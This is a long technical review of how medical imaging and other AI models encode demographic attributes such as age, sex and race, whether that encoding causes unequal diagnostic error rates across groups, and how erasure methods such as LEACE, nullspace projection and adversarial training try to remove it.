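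In the two relevant studies of race, Brown and colleagues measured error rates, while Kim and colleagues measured AUROC, which can barely change even when error rates change substantially. Suppose 20% of patients are Black, the disease is equally common in both groups, and a model's scores for sick and healthy patients follow bell curves whose averages are 1.5 standard deviations apart. If the model raises every Black patient's score by 0.2 standard deviations, the overall AUROC falls by only 0.0008. But at a threshold where the false-positive rate is 10% for White patients, it is 14% for Black patients. Brown and colleagues also trained whole networks on a different hospital's X-rays, whereas Kim and colleagues used frozen networks, so their results could differ for several reasons.

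Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, test predictions directly by using an image generator to change a patient's apparent age and sex. They made 16 versions of each chest X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. To check the method, they added a constant to the scores that a model gave women for fluid around the lungs, which didn't change the AUROC within either sex. The model's average error on the original images, measured by a standard training loss, was 0.444 before the change and 0.443 after a moderately large one. On the generated images it rose from 0.594 to 0.771, so the method revealed a bias that the usual measures did not show.

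The results depend on the quality of the generator. If it also adds signs of disease when it makes a patient look older, the prediction should change, but this correct response will look like reliance on age.

### What linear tests on frozen models miss

Sharma, like Kim and colleagues, removed only linear information. Afterwards, a small neural network could still predict race in the Boston X-rays with an AUROC of 0.91 (the figure for sex, mentioned earlier, was 0.97). In ODIR-5K, a similar network predicted from RETFound's embedding whether patients were 60 or older almost as well after the removal as before, with an AUROC of about 0.72. If a hospital adds a non-linear classifier to the embedding, the resulting model could therefore rely on information that these tests never removed.

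To address this, Kim and colleagues repeated their test for five attributes with a non-linear removal method. Heart failure and age still had the largest effects, while sex and race had the smallest, about a fifth as large as that of heart failure. The ranking is therefore less likely to be an artifact of the linear method, but some demographic information probably survived the non-linear removal too.

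A probe that succeeds after the removal may only be detecting a disease that is more common in one group. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes this problem in general terms. A difference in disease rates could explain a modest AUROC, but hardly one of 0.97 for sex.

Both studies also retrained the disease classifier after each removal, so they measured whether a classifier needs the attribute, not whether an existing one uses it. Suppose a hospital's model relies on age, but a retrained model could do equally well using the shape of the heart. The test would find no loss in performance, even though the hospital's model uses age. To test an existing model, researchers would have to remove the information without retraining and see which predictions change. Tschantz draws the same distinction between testing a fixed model and testing the algorithm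 that trains it.

The tests also miss cases where earlier layers use an attribute in a way that leaves no trace in the embedding, as in the example of broken wrists.

Fine-tuning a foundation model, which means training it further for a particular task, can change how much it relies on an attribute. Sharma fine-tuned part of RETFound on PAPILA three times. The AUROC for glaucoma hardly changed, going from 0.826 to between 0.827 and 0.837. But in healthy eyes, the correlation between the glaucoma score and age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, so the fine-tuned models depended more on age without being noticeably more accurate. On ODIR-5K, where age is only weakly associated with glaucoma, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91 and the correlation only from 0.11 to 0.15. The datasets differ both in size and in how strongly age is associated with glaucoma, so the comparison doesn't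 show which of these explains the different results.

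## Does encoding lead to unequal results for different groups?

Encoding can contribute to unequal results. But some models encode an attribute strongly and still have similar error rates for each group, and others have unequal error rates for unrelated reasons. The main evidence for a link is that when researchers train many versions of the same model, the versions that encode more demographic information tend to have larger gaps between groups.

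### Models that encode more tend to be less fair

The broadest evidence comes from *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained some networks on chest X-rays from the Boston archive and others on skin or eye images. All three kinds encoded demographic attributes and had unequal error rates across groups. The researchers focused on errors that could delay care, such as missing a disease or wrongly returning "no finding". In the X-ray networks, these error rates differed between age groups by as much as 30 percentage points.

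They then trained many versions of each X-ray network with different settings. For each version, they measured how well a probe could predict an attribute and compared that with the size of the gap.

| What the network detects | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
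| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are strong, but they don't show that encoding caused the gaps. The settings, such as how quickly the weights change during training, affect everything a network learns, so a setting that makes a network fit Boston's records more closely could increase both the encoding and the gap. The p-values also imply that each correlation comes from only about 24 to 34 networks, some of which shared the same settings. The shortcut test by Brown and colleagues is better evidence of a causal link, because they deliberately changed how strongly their networks encoded age.

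Yang, Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the networks. One method, GroupDRO, gives more weight in training to the groups with the most errors. Another, DANN, trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the embedding, and trains the disease network to make that prediction fail. Without correction, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Both methods could close this gap on other Boston X-rays with little loss of AUROC. DANN's success suggests that encoding contributed to the gap, while GroupDRO's is weaker evidence because it isn't designed to remove demographic information.

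Among the "no finding" networks, those with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age. One explanation is that age is useful medical information. A well-calibrated model can then miss more of the disease in younger women, as in the earlier example of ambiguous X-rays. Forcing the error rates to be equal makes the predicted risks less accurate for at least one age group.

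### Fairness at one hospital may not carry over to another

The researchers tested the Boston networks on five other archives, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston generally had a higher AUROC elsewhere too, but a small gap in Boston didn't reliably mean a small gap elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of finding and attribute, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and below 0.5 in another three. Similarly, a network trained on Stanford data wrongly returned "no finding" about equally often for ill women and ill men at Stanford, but 3.2 percentage points more often for women in Boston.

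Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that networks whose embeddings revealed the least about demographic attributes had smaller gaps, on average, at the new hospitals. A developer who has only Boston's data might instead choose the network with the smallest gap there. Of the six training methods the researchers compared, DANN gave the smallest average gap.

A possible reason is that the link between age and disease differs between hospitals. For example, 40% of Boston's X-rays have the label "no finding", compared with 10% of Stanford's. A network that learned to adjust for age in Boston could adjust wrongly elsewhere, and this is less of a risk for a network that encodes little about age.

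The result is an average over 42 combinations of archive, finding and attribute. Only eight involved race, and all eight came from Stanford's archive because the other four archives don't record it. The paper gives p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which is far smaller than 42 results could produce. The researchers seem to have counted 1,000 random resamples of their results as separate pieces of evidence.

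### A foundation model with larger gaps

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) tested a proprietary foundation model pretrained on more than 800,000 X-rays from India and the United States. Outside developers can get its embeddings but can't change its weights. The researchers trained three disease classifiers on these embeddings and compared them with an ordinary network trained on the Stanford archive.

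The three main components of each model's embeddings mostly separate ill patients from healthy ones. On these components, 10 of 12 comparisons between sexes or races showed a significant difference in the foundation model, compared with 4 of 12 in the ordinary network.

They then scored each classifier by its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. For "no finding", the foundation model's scores were 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than its average across groups. For fluid around the lungs, they were 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. If the average score were 0.60, an 11% drop could mean detecting 73% of cases instead of 80%, with a false-positive rate of 20% in both cases. The ordinary network had smaller gaps. The researchers had matched the groups in the test set by age and disease prevalence, so neither is likely to explain the foundation model's larger gaps.

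Glocker and colleagues conclude that the biases in the embeddings led to the disparities, but the comparison can't establish this. It involved only two models, which differed in much more than how strongly they encoded sex and race. All of the ordinary network's layers were trained on Stanford X-rays, while the foundation model's layers were frozen after being trained mostly on X-rays from India. The foundation model also did worse overall, so its embeddings may have lacked information needed to detect disease in some patients. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't trace the origin of the biases.

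### Cancer slides

A Harvard-led study published in December 2025 tested four pathology models on slides of 20 types of cancer. Caruso reports in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* that accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and types of breast cancer in younger patients. Kun-Hsing Yu, the study's senior author, says this happens because the models extract demographic information from the slides and rely on patterns specific to each group.

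But the team's three explanations don't all require a model to infer anyone's demographic group:

- The training data contain fewer slides from some groups.
- Some cancers are more common in certain groups, and the models become better at diagnosing them in those groups.
- The models use signs of genetic mutations to identify a cancer, and some of these mutations are less common in certain groups.

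Suppose a mutation leaves visible traces in 60% of White patients with a certain cancer and 30% of Black patients with it. A model that recognizes the cancer only by these traces will detect 60% of cases in White patients and 30% in Black patients without inferring anyone's race. A probe could use the traces to predict race among these patients, with an AUROC of 0.65. The encoding and the disparity would both come from the mutation, and neither would cause the other.

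The team developed a training method called FAIR-Path to reduce the disparities. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to make the embeddings of some images more alike and those of others less alike. FAIR-Path emphasizes differences between cancer types and plays down differences between demographic groups. Caruso reports that it reduced the disparities by about 88%.

This shows that developers can reduce the disparities without collecting perfectly representative data. It doesn't show that inferring demographics caused the disparities, because FAIR-Path also trains the models to distinguish cancers more clearly. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing a version that emphasizes cancer types but ignores demographic groups.

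The hospital is another possible source of bias. UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* describes how slides can carry a digital signature of the place that produced them. If a hospital has many Black patients and unusually poor survival rates, a model could predict poor survival from the signature. It might then be wrong about many of that hospital's patients without using race.

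### Strong encoding without a large gap

Askari and Golnari provide evidence both for and against a link between encoding and unequal results. They trained classifiers on several foundation models' frozen embeddings of X-rays from Stanford. The table covers BiomedCLIP, a model for biomedical images, and RAD-DINO, a model for X-rays. The gap is the difference between groups, in percentage points, in how often the classifiers wrongly returned "no finding".

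| | BiomedCLIP: probe AUROC | Gap before erasure | Gap after erasure | RAD-DINO: probe AUROC | Gap before erasure | Gap after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (under 40 compared with 60 to 80) | 0.78 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 0.90 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Race (Black compared with White) | 0.68 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 0.78 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| Sex | 0.89 | near 0 | near 0 | 1.00 | near 0 | near 0 |

Both models encoded sex most strongly, but the gap between women and men was close to zero. RAD-DINO encoded age more strongly than BiomedCLIP but had a smaller age gap. How strongly a model encodes an attribute therefore doesn't reliably predict the size of the disparity.

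But erasing sex, race and age narrowed the age gaps in both models, which suggests the encoded information contributed to them. With BiomedCLIP, the gap for patients under 40 shrank by 11.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.3 to 15.3. The gap for patients over 80 reversed. The classifiers missed illness in them 2.7 points less often than in patients aged 60 to 80 before erasure, and 3.5 points more often afterward. The change in the race gap could be due to chance, partly because probably only about 150 of the 3,000 test patients were Black.

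These results are consistent with the classifiers using age as medical information, since younger people are more often healthy. If so, the gap would depend on encoding even if the labels were correct. The experiment can't confirm this, because it erased all three attributes together. It also used only three training runs, so the confidence intervals are rough.

Other studies found large gaps that seem to have little to do with encoding. Kim and colleagues measured a race gap of 0.069, while removing race caused a loss of 0.0015. Parikh and colleagues trained ordinary models on several datasets outside medicine. Probes predicted people's group about equally well in a Dutch dataset (0.77) and one on crime in US communities (0.79). But the models' departure from equalized odds was 0.05 on the Dutch data and 0.20 on the crime data.

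*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* describes a model that reads pathology reports to identify where in the body a cancer started. The researchers removed the features that helped predict both the cancer's location and the patient's race. A measure of accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points for White, Black and Asian patients, and fairness hardly changed. But few features helped with both predictions, so this model may never have depended much on race.

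### Encoding and privacy

Encoding could also harm patients by making their records easier to identify. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a patient's record was in a model's training data. Askari and Golnari tested whether patients whose demographic group is easier to predict are also more exposed to this attack:

1. Train 200 classifiers on the frozen embeddings, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, so that every patient is in the training data of exactly 100 classifiers.
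2. For each X-ray, record how strongly each classifier's output supports the correct labels.
3. Compare the classifiers that trained on the X-ray with those that didn't, using θ = Φ((μ_in − μ_out)/√(σ_in² + σ_out²)). Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores from step 2, for the classifiers that trained on the X-ray ("in") and those that didn't ("out"). The result is an AUROC.
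4. Check whether θ is higher for patients whose sex, race or age group a probe predicts more confidently.

All 72 correlations in the Stanford archive were close to zero, and none was larger than 0.035. Erasing demographic information didn't reduce patients' exposure to the attack. Longer training greatly increased it. For one type of RAD-DINO classifier, training for 30 passes through the data instead of 5 raised the attack's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.91 without improving disease detection. Patients with unusual findings were also more exposed.

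In a second archive, from the US government hospital, patients whose age was easier to predict were slightly less exposed to the privacy attack in some tests. Encoding therefore doesn't seem to make this kind of attack easier. But the result concerns privacy, so it isn't evidence about whether encoding causes unequal diagnoses.

### Pretraining can narrow a gap

Patel, An and Chen (2026), in *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?*, found smaller racial gaps in accuracy with a pretrained foundation model than with two models trained from scratch. They used ECGs from 187,694 patients with high blood pressure or a previous heart attack to predict who would develop heart failure. They measured accuracy by the C-index, the chance that the model assigns the higher risk to whichever of two patients develops heart failure first.

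| Model | C-index | Gap between the best- and worst-served racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| Foundation model, pretrained and frozen | 0.791 | 0.028 |
| Same design without pretraining | 0.789 | 0.055 |

All three models were most accurate for Black patients, and the gaps between women and men were below 0.009. The last two models share a design, so the difference between their racial gaps suggests that pretraining narrowed the gap. But one was frozen while the other trained all its layers, which could also have affected the result. Patel and colleagues didn't test whether the differences in gaps were statistically significant, and only about 400 Asian patients developed heart failure.

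The foundation model had the smallest gap between groups, but it was less accurate than the small network for White, Black and Asian patients. Choosing it for that reason would mean worse predictions for all three groups.

The researchers didn't measure encoding, but the earlier study of pulse and ECG signals found that pretraining often preserves demographic information. If it did so here, the foundation model encoded race and still had the smallest gap. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* also suggests that the richer embeddings of large foundation models may reduce disparities by race, insurance and age. The chest X-ray foundation model had the opposite result, so pretraining probably doesn't affect fairness the same way in every model.

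### Other causes of unequal results

Jones and Glocker distinguish three ways a dataset can produce disparities. In one group, a disease can be more common, its labels can be less accurate, or it can look different in the images. The third can happen when clinics in one region refer patients for ultrasound later, so those patients' scans show more advanced disease. Poor image quality has a similar effect. Having few training images from a group can also contribute to disparities.

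| Cause | Does the model have to recognize the group? |
|---|---|
| Different prevalence | Yes, if the disease looks the same in both groups |
| Random label errors in one group | Yes, otherwise the errors affect both groups |
| Different appearance or image quality | No |
| Few training images from one group | No |

Suppose a model gives healthy patients an average score of 0 and ill patients an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1. In a second group, blurrier images lower the average for ill patients to 1.5. With a threshold of 1, the model detects 84% of cases in the first group and 69% in the second. In each group, 16% of healthy patients get a false alarm. Removing all information about group from the embedding wouldn't restore the detail lost in the blurrier images.

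Finding the cause can require evidence from outside the dataset. Suppose that among patients with a certain shadow on their X-ray, doctors have labeled 80% as ill in group A and 40% in group B. Doctors may be missing half the cases in group B, or the shadow may be a less reliable sign of disease in that group. A fair model should treat the shadow the same way in both groups if doctors are missing cases, but differently if the shadow is less reliable. The images, labels and group records would be identical either way, so Jones and Glocker argue that every method for measuring or reducing bias depends on assumptions about how the data arose.

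### Experiments that can separate the causes

To isolate the effect of biased labels, Jones and colleagues relabeled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy, then probed the resulting models. Models trained on the altered labels encoded a group more strongly when the images contained more information about it, but the researchers found no significant relationship with the original labels. Biased labels can therefore increase encoding, so a high probe score and a large gap between groups in the same model may both be signs of a labeling problem.

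*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) introduced label errors into data for a model that classifies breast density in mammograms. The groups were images from three manufacturers' machines, which a network can tell apart. When the errors affected the largest group, that group's true-positive rate fell only slightly if the researchers set the threshold using correct labels, but fell to 52% if they used labels with the same errors. Only the threshold differed, so a difference in encoding can't explain the gap between these two results.

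Another approach is to keep the data the same and change only the encoding, as Brown and colleagues did. Erasure does this too, but a fair comparison would also require removing random directions as a control, and erasing age, race and sex separately.

Testing corrections one at a time can also help show whether encoding leads to unequal results. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* tested two corrections on a pneumonia model whose training images were 57% male. The AUROC gap between the sexes was 0.027 after training on equal numbers of women and men, and 0.003 after adversarial training, which penalizes a network for encoding sex. This suggests that encoded information about sex mattered more than the imbalance in the training data. But using both corrections together widened the gap in the share of pneumonia cases detected, so the conclusion depends on the measure.

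Developers can check whether a model relies on which hospital the data came from by training it on some hospitals and testing it on others. UChicago Medicine also suggests ensuring that each outcome is equally common at every site in the training data. Researchers can test whether a gap between groups comes from having too few images of one group by adding more and seeing whether the gap shrinks. They need a more reliable reference, such as biopsy results, to check for label errors.

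## Can the information be removed, and does removing it make a model fairer?

Developers can hide an attribute such as sex from linear classifiers, but more flexible classifiers can often still predict it. Removing part of the information has made some models fairer, but removing all of it can make a model less accurate and less fair, especially if the condition it predicts is more common in one group.

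### Changing how the network trains

Adversarial training, the approach behind DANN, pits the main network against a second one, the adversary, which tries to predict the attribute from the embedding. A gradient reversal layer sits between the two. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) gives its two rules, where h is the embedding and I is the identity matrix:

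forward: GRL(h) = h

backward: ∂GRL(h)/∂h = −λI

The layer passes the embedding to the adversary unchanged. During training, it multiplies the corrections sent back through the network by −λ, so they adjust the main network to make the adversary less accurate. A larger λ strengthens the training to hide the attribute.

In adversarial training, the main network only has to prevent the adversary it trains against from predicting the demographic attribute. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers until the adversary was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. A new classifier trained on the finished embeddings did substantially better. Adversarial training had removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's accuracy suggested.

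In *Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development* (2025), Tohyama, Han and colleagues tried adversarial training on 7,169 heart ultrasound exams from a Boston hospital. Stronger settings made sex somewhat harder to predict but substantially worsened the model's diagnoses. Race was about equally easy to predict at every setting, and the gaps in accuracy between racial groups didn't narrow.

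Distribution matching replaces the adversary with a penalty for any difference between the groups' embeddings. A common penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are the embeddings of two random women, y and y′ are those of two random men, and k measures how similar two embeddings are. The penalty is zero when embeddings are no more similar within each sex than between the sexes. Parikh and colleagues tested the penalty on chest X-rays from Stanford. Without it, a probe predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.96, and the model detected edema (fluid in the lungs) with an AUROC of 0.84. With it, the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.65, and the model's AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.82.

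### Editing a finished embedding

Other methods leave the network alone and edit its embeddings, which helps developers who can't retrain a foundation model. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. Its weights w point in some direction in the embedding.
2. Remove the part of each embedding x that lies along that direction, by replacing x with x − (w·x)w/‖w‖².
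3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always choosing the most common group.

One test used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. At first, a linear classifier perfectly separated words associated with women from words associated with men. After 35 rounds of removing gender information, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85%.

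Each round of removal also discards information that might be useful for something else. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that removing a single direction, between the two groups' averages, protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that under the usual training losses, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at telling two groups apart exactly when the groups have the same average embedding. A linear classifier gives each person the score b + w·x, so if the groups' average embeddings are equal, their average scores are too. The usual losses are convex, so spreading scores out around their average can't reduce the expected loss. The classifier therefore does best by giving everyone the same score.

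LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

The formula works in four steps:

1. Subtract the overall average embedding, μ.
2. Multiply by W, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction.
3. Use P to keep only the part that correlates with the attribute.
4. Undo the rescaling with W⁺, and subtract the result from the original embedding.

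With two groups, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

where d is the difference between the groups' average embeddings and Σ records how the entries vary together. The formula turns that difference into d − d = 0.

Suppose an embedding has two entries, the measured length of a bone and the magnification of the X-ray, and only length differs on average between women and men. Removing the direction between the groups' averages would give everyone the same length. LEACE instead replaces each measured length with the length predicted from the magnification, so the edited entry still varies with magnification as the original did.

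### Why a non-linear classifier can still succeed

Two groups can have the same average embedding and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose an embedding is a single number, equally likely to be −1 or 1 for a woman and −3 or 3 for a man. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, and a logistic regression gives the number a weight of zero. But its square is 1 for every woman and 9 for every man, so a classifier that can square the number separates the groups perfectly.

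Even a simple cutoff can predict sex here. Calling everyone above 2 a man would be correct for all the women and half the men, or 75% of people if the groups are the same size. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers convex losses and accuracy isn't a convex loss.

The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. In new patients, the groups' averages will differ slightly, and more so if the eraser was fitted on little data.

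In the Stanford X-rays, the strongest probe that Parikh and colleagues tried predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.96 both before and after LEACE. After adversarial training, the AUROC was about 0.95. Sharma's study of eye photographs had a similar result for age after linear erasure. Anyone claiming that a method has removed an attribute therefore needs to name the classifiers that failed to predict it.

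### Full independence forces demographic parity

Suppose a method did remove everything. The embedding z would then have the same distribution in every group a:

p(z | a) = p(z).

Anything computed from the embedding alone would too, including the prediction ŷ:

p(ŷ | a) = p(ŷ).

This is demographic parity. It holds for any last layer and any threshold, as long as neither uses the attribute.

If a disease is more common in one group, demographic parity guarantees errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that the two groups' error rates must satisfy

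e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|,

where π is the prevalence in each group. To see why, let q be the share of people the model flags, which is the same in both groups. If 20% of a group is flagged but only 10% is ill, the model must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. In general, e_A is at least the distance between q and π_A, and e_B is at least the distance between q and π_B. Together, those distances can't be smaller than the distance between π_A and π_B.

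If 10% of group A and 30% of group B are ill, the error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. The table shows the best possible results for three choices of q.

| Share flagged in each group | Error rate: A / B | True-positive rate: A / B | False-positive rate: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% / 20% | 100% / 33% | 0% / 0% |
| 20% | 10% / 10% | 100% / 67% | 11% / 0% |
| 30% | 20% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 22% / 0% |

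At least one group always has an error rate of 10% or more, and none of the three choices satisfies equalized odds. In the second row, the model flags some healthy people in group A and misses some ill people in group B, even if their X-rays would have allowed a perfect diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues point out that forcing the groups' embeddings to match can mean treating similar patients differently because of their group, which removal was supposed to prevent.

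The bound counts errors against whatever labels the developers use. In the earlier example of unequal testing, a disease affected 10% of both groups, but the records showed 8% and 5%. Predictions from an embedding independent of the group would have to include some errors when checked against the records, but they wouldn't have to include any about who is really ill. The case against full independence is therefore strongest when the difference in prevalence is real.

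### Independence within each outcome

A weaker goal is to make the embedding independent of the group only among people with the same outcome y:

p(z | y, a) = p(z | y).

If ill women and ill men have the same distribution of embeddings, and healthy women and healthy men do too, then predictions made from those embeddings have equal true-positive and false-positive rates for both sexes. This is called equalized odds. Perfect predictions are still possible, because the share of people flagged as ill can differ between women and men.

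Unlike full independence, this property still holds when prevalence changes. If a disease becomes more common in women but ill women look the same as before, the embeddings of ill women and ill men will still match. But the overall distributions for women and men will no longer match, because a larger share of the women are ill.

One drawback is poorer calibration. When prevalence differs between two groups, risk scores that have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome generally can't be calibrated for both, as with the screening test in the first section.

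Matching the distribution of embeddings across groups can also hide differences in severity. Suppose 70% of the ill patients in one group have severe disease, compared with 30% in the other. Embeddings that recorded severity accurately would be distributed differently in each group, so matching them means giving some severe cases in one group the same embeddings as mild cases in the other. A doctor could then no longer tell from the model's output how ill a patient was.

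### What happened on real data

Parikh and colleagues tested both goals on five datasets of ordinary records and two chest X-ray tasks. They used fair normalizing flows, a method that learns reversible transformations to make the groups' distributions more similar. In the Adult dataset, the models predicted from US census records who earned more than $50,000. In the Dutch dataset, they predicted who had a high-level occupation. Sex was the demographic attribute in both datasets.

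To widen the difference in prevalence between women and men, the researchers discarded half the women with a positive label. This left 6% of women and 31% of men as high earners in the Adult training data, and 20% of women and 62% of men in high-level occupations in the Dutch training data.

| Dataset and goal | AUROC for the task | AUROC of the best probe for sex | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
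|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, no removal | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult, full independence | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult, independence within each outcome | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch, no removal | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch, full independence | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch, independence within each outcome | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Aiming for full independence nearly eliminated the demographic-parity gap, as expected from the theory, but it made the models much less accurate and their error rates less equal. Aiming for independence within each outcome reduced accuracy only slightly and narrowed the equalized-odds gap in both datasets.

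The Dutch result is more robust. With the original prevalences, full independence still left an equalized-odds gap of 0.27. The Adult result depends on the threshold, which the table sets at the value that best separated positive from negative cases in validation data. With a threshold of 0.5, full independence shrank the Adult gap from 0.39 to 0.06, because the model then predicted that hardly anyone was a high earner. Two groups can have equal true-positive rates because the model misses nearly all the positive cases in both.

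Full independence narrowed the gap in other cases, from 0.15 to 0.11 in data on criminal reoffending and from about 0.10 to 0.05 in both X-ray tasks. Probes could still predict sex from the X-ray embeddings with an AUROC above 0.6, so the removal was incomplete.

### What the diagnosis itself reveals

A hospital that shares embeddings may want to hide an attribute for privacy, even if its models are fair. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The embeddings were meant for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. A chest tube isn't a demographic attribute, but the mathematics of hiding it is the same.

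They separate two ways of inferring whether a patient has a tube. Imputation uses the diagnosis alone. About 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of patients without one, so guessing "tube" for everyone with a collapsed lung gives an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.88 − 0.11)/2, or about 0.89. No edit to the embedding can prevent this if the recipient is supposed to learn the diagnosis. Conditional leakage uses what the embedding reveals beyond the diagnosis, such as which of two patients with a collapsed lung has a tube.

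LEACE works on the whole population, so it doesn't distinguish the two. He and colleagues prove that a useful embedding can't satisfy both LEACE's guarantee and the same guarantee within each diagnosis group. Suppose a linear score for collapsed lung contains no information about the tube within diagnosis groups. Its average is m in patients without a collapsed lung and m + s in patients with one, whether or not they have a tube. The average is then m + 0.88s among all patients with a tube and m + 0.11s among all patients without one. LEACE requires these averages to be equal, so s must be zero, and the score no longer detects a collapsed lung.

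Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), uses nearly the same formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺P_C W(x − μ).

P_C covers two directions: the average difference a tube makes among patients with a collapsed lung, and the same difference among patients without one. The hospital needs each patient's diagnosis and tube status to fit the eraser but not to apply it to new patients. The table gives AUROCs for the X-ray foundation model RAD-DINO.

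| What a classifier predicts | Original embedding | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that the linear classifier had lost with LEACE. It hid the tube about as well as LEACE did, but neither method hid it well, because the attackers could use non-linear classifiers.

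An ordinary privacy check would have missed this. After LEACE, an attacker who didn't have the diagnosis predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.804. Since the diagnosis alone predicts it with an AUROC of 0.89, an auditor might conclude that the embedding reveals nothing beyond the diagnosis.

Residualization, the simpler method that Kim and colleagues used, did worse than no erasure. After residualization, a small neural network detected the tube among patients with the same diagnosis better than it had from the original embeddings, by 0.066 to 0.142 across three foundation models.

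These losses in accuracy depend on how strongly the attribute and the diagnosis are associated, and few demographic attributes are as closely tied to a disease as a chest tube is to a collapsed lung. In the X-ray archive mentioned in the first section, the shares of White and Black patients' scans labeled as showing fluid around the lungs differed by 0.11. The corresponding difference for chest tubes and collapsed lungs was 0.77. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, and TC-LEACE clearly outperformed LEACE only in pairs with a difference above 0.11. Ordinary LEACE would therefore probably reduce accuracy only slightly for many demographic attributes, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that removing race from X-ray embeddings hardly mattered.

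### Where removal has helped

Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to predict people's professions from 393,423 online biographies. When the classifier used embeddings from the language model BERT, its true-positive rates for women and men differed by a root mean square of 0.184 across 28 professions. Nullspace projection cut this gap to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. When the classifier used word counts instead, nullspace projection cut the gap from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose slightly.

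In the same kind of test, LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the edited embeddings, the gap rose again to 0.158. This may be because LEACE equalized the average embeddings of all women and all men, while the gap is measured between women and men in the same profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had trained each of their gender classifiers on people from a single profession, so their method was already removing gender information within professions.

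Partial removal worked well for chest X-rays. At a medium setting, with full independence as the goal, the equalized-odds gap between women and men for edema fell from 0.102 to 0.019, while the AUROC fell only from 0.839 to 0.835. The results for an enlarged heart were similar. But calibration suffered. For edema, the gap between the average predicted risk and the true rate differed between the sexes by 1.3 percentage points before removal and 6.2 after.

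Earlier sections described how FAIR-Path also reduced disparities in cancer diagnosis and how erasure narrowed age gaps in chest X-rays. Parikh and colleagues suggest that such methods have often helped because they removed only some of the demographic information. Ordinary training can encode an attribute more strongly than is necessary for the task, and weakening it discourages shortcuts without destroying useful evidence. They recommend keeping only as much demographic information as is necessary for accurate and fair predictions. This is sensible, but nobody can calculate the right amount in advance, so developers would have to try several settings and compare the results.

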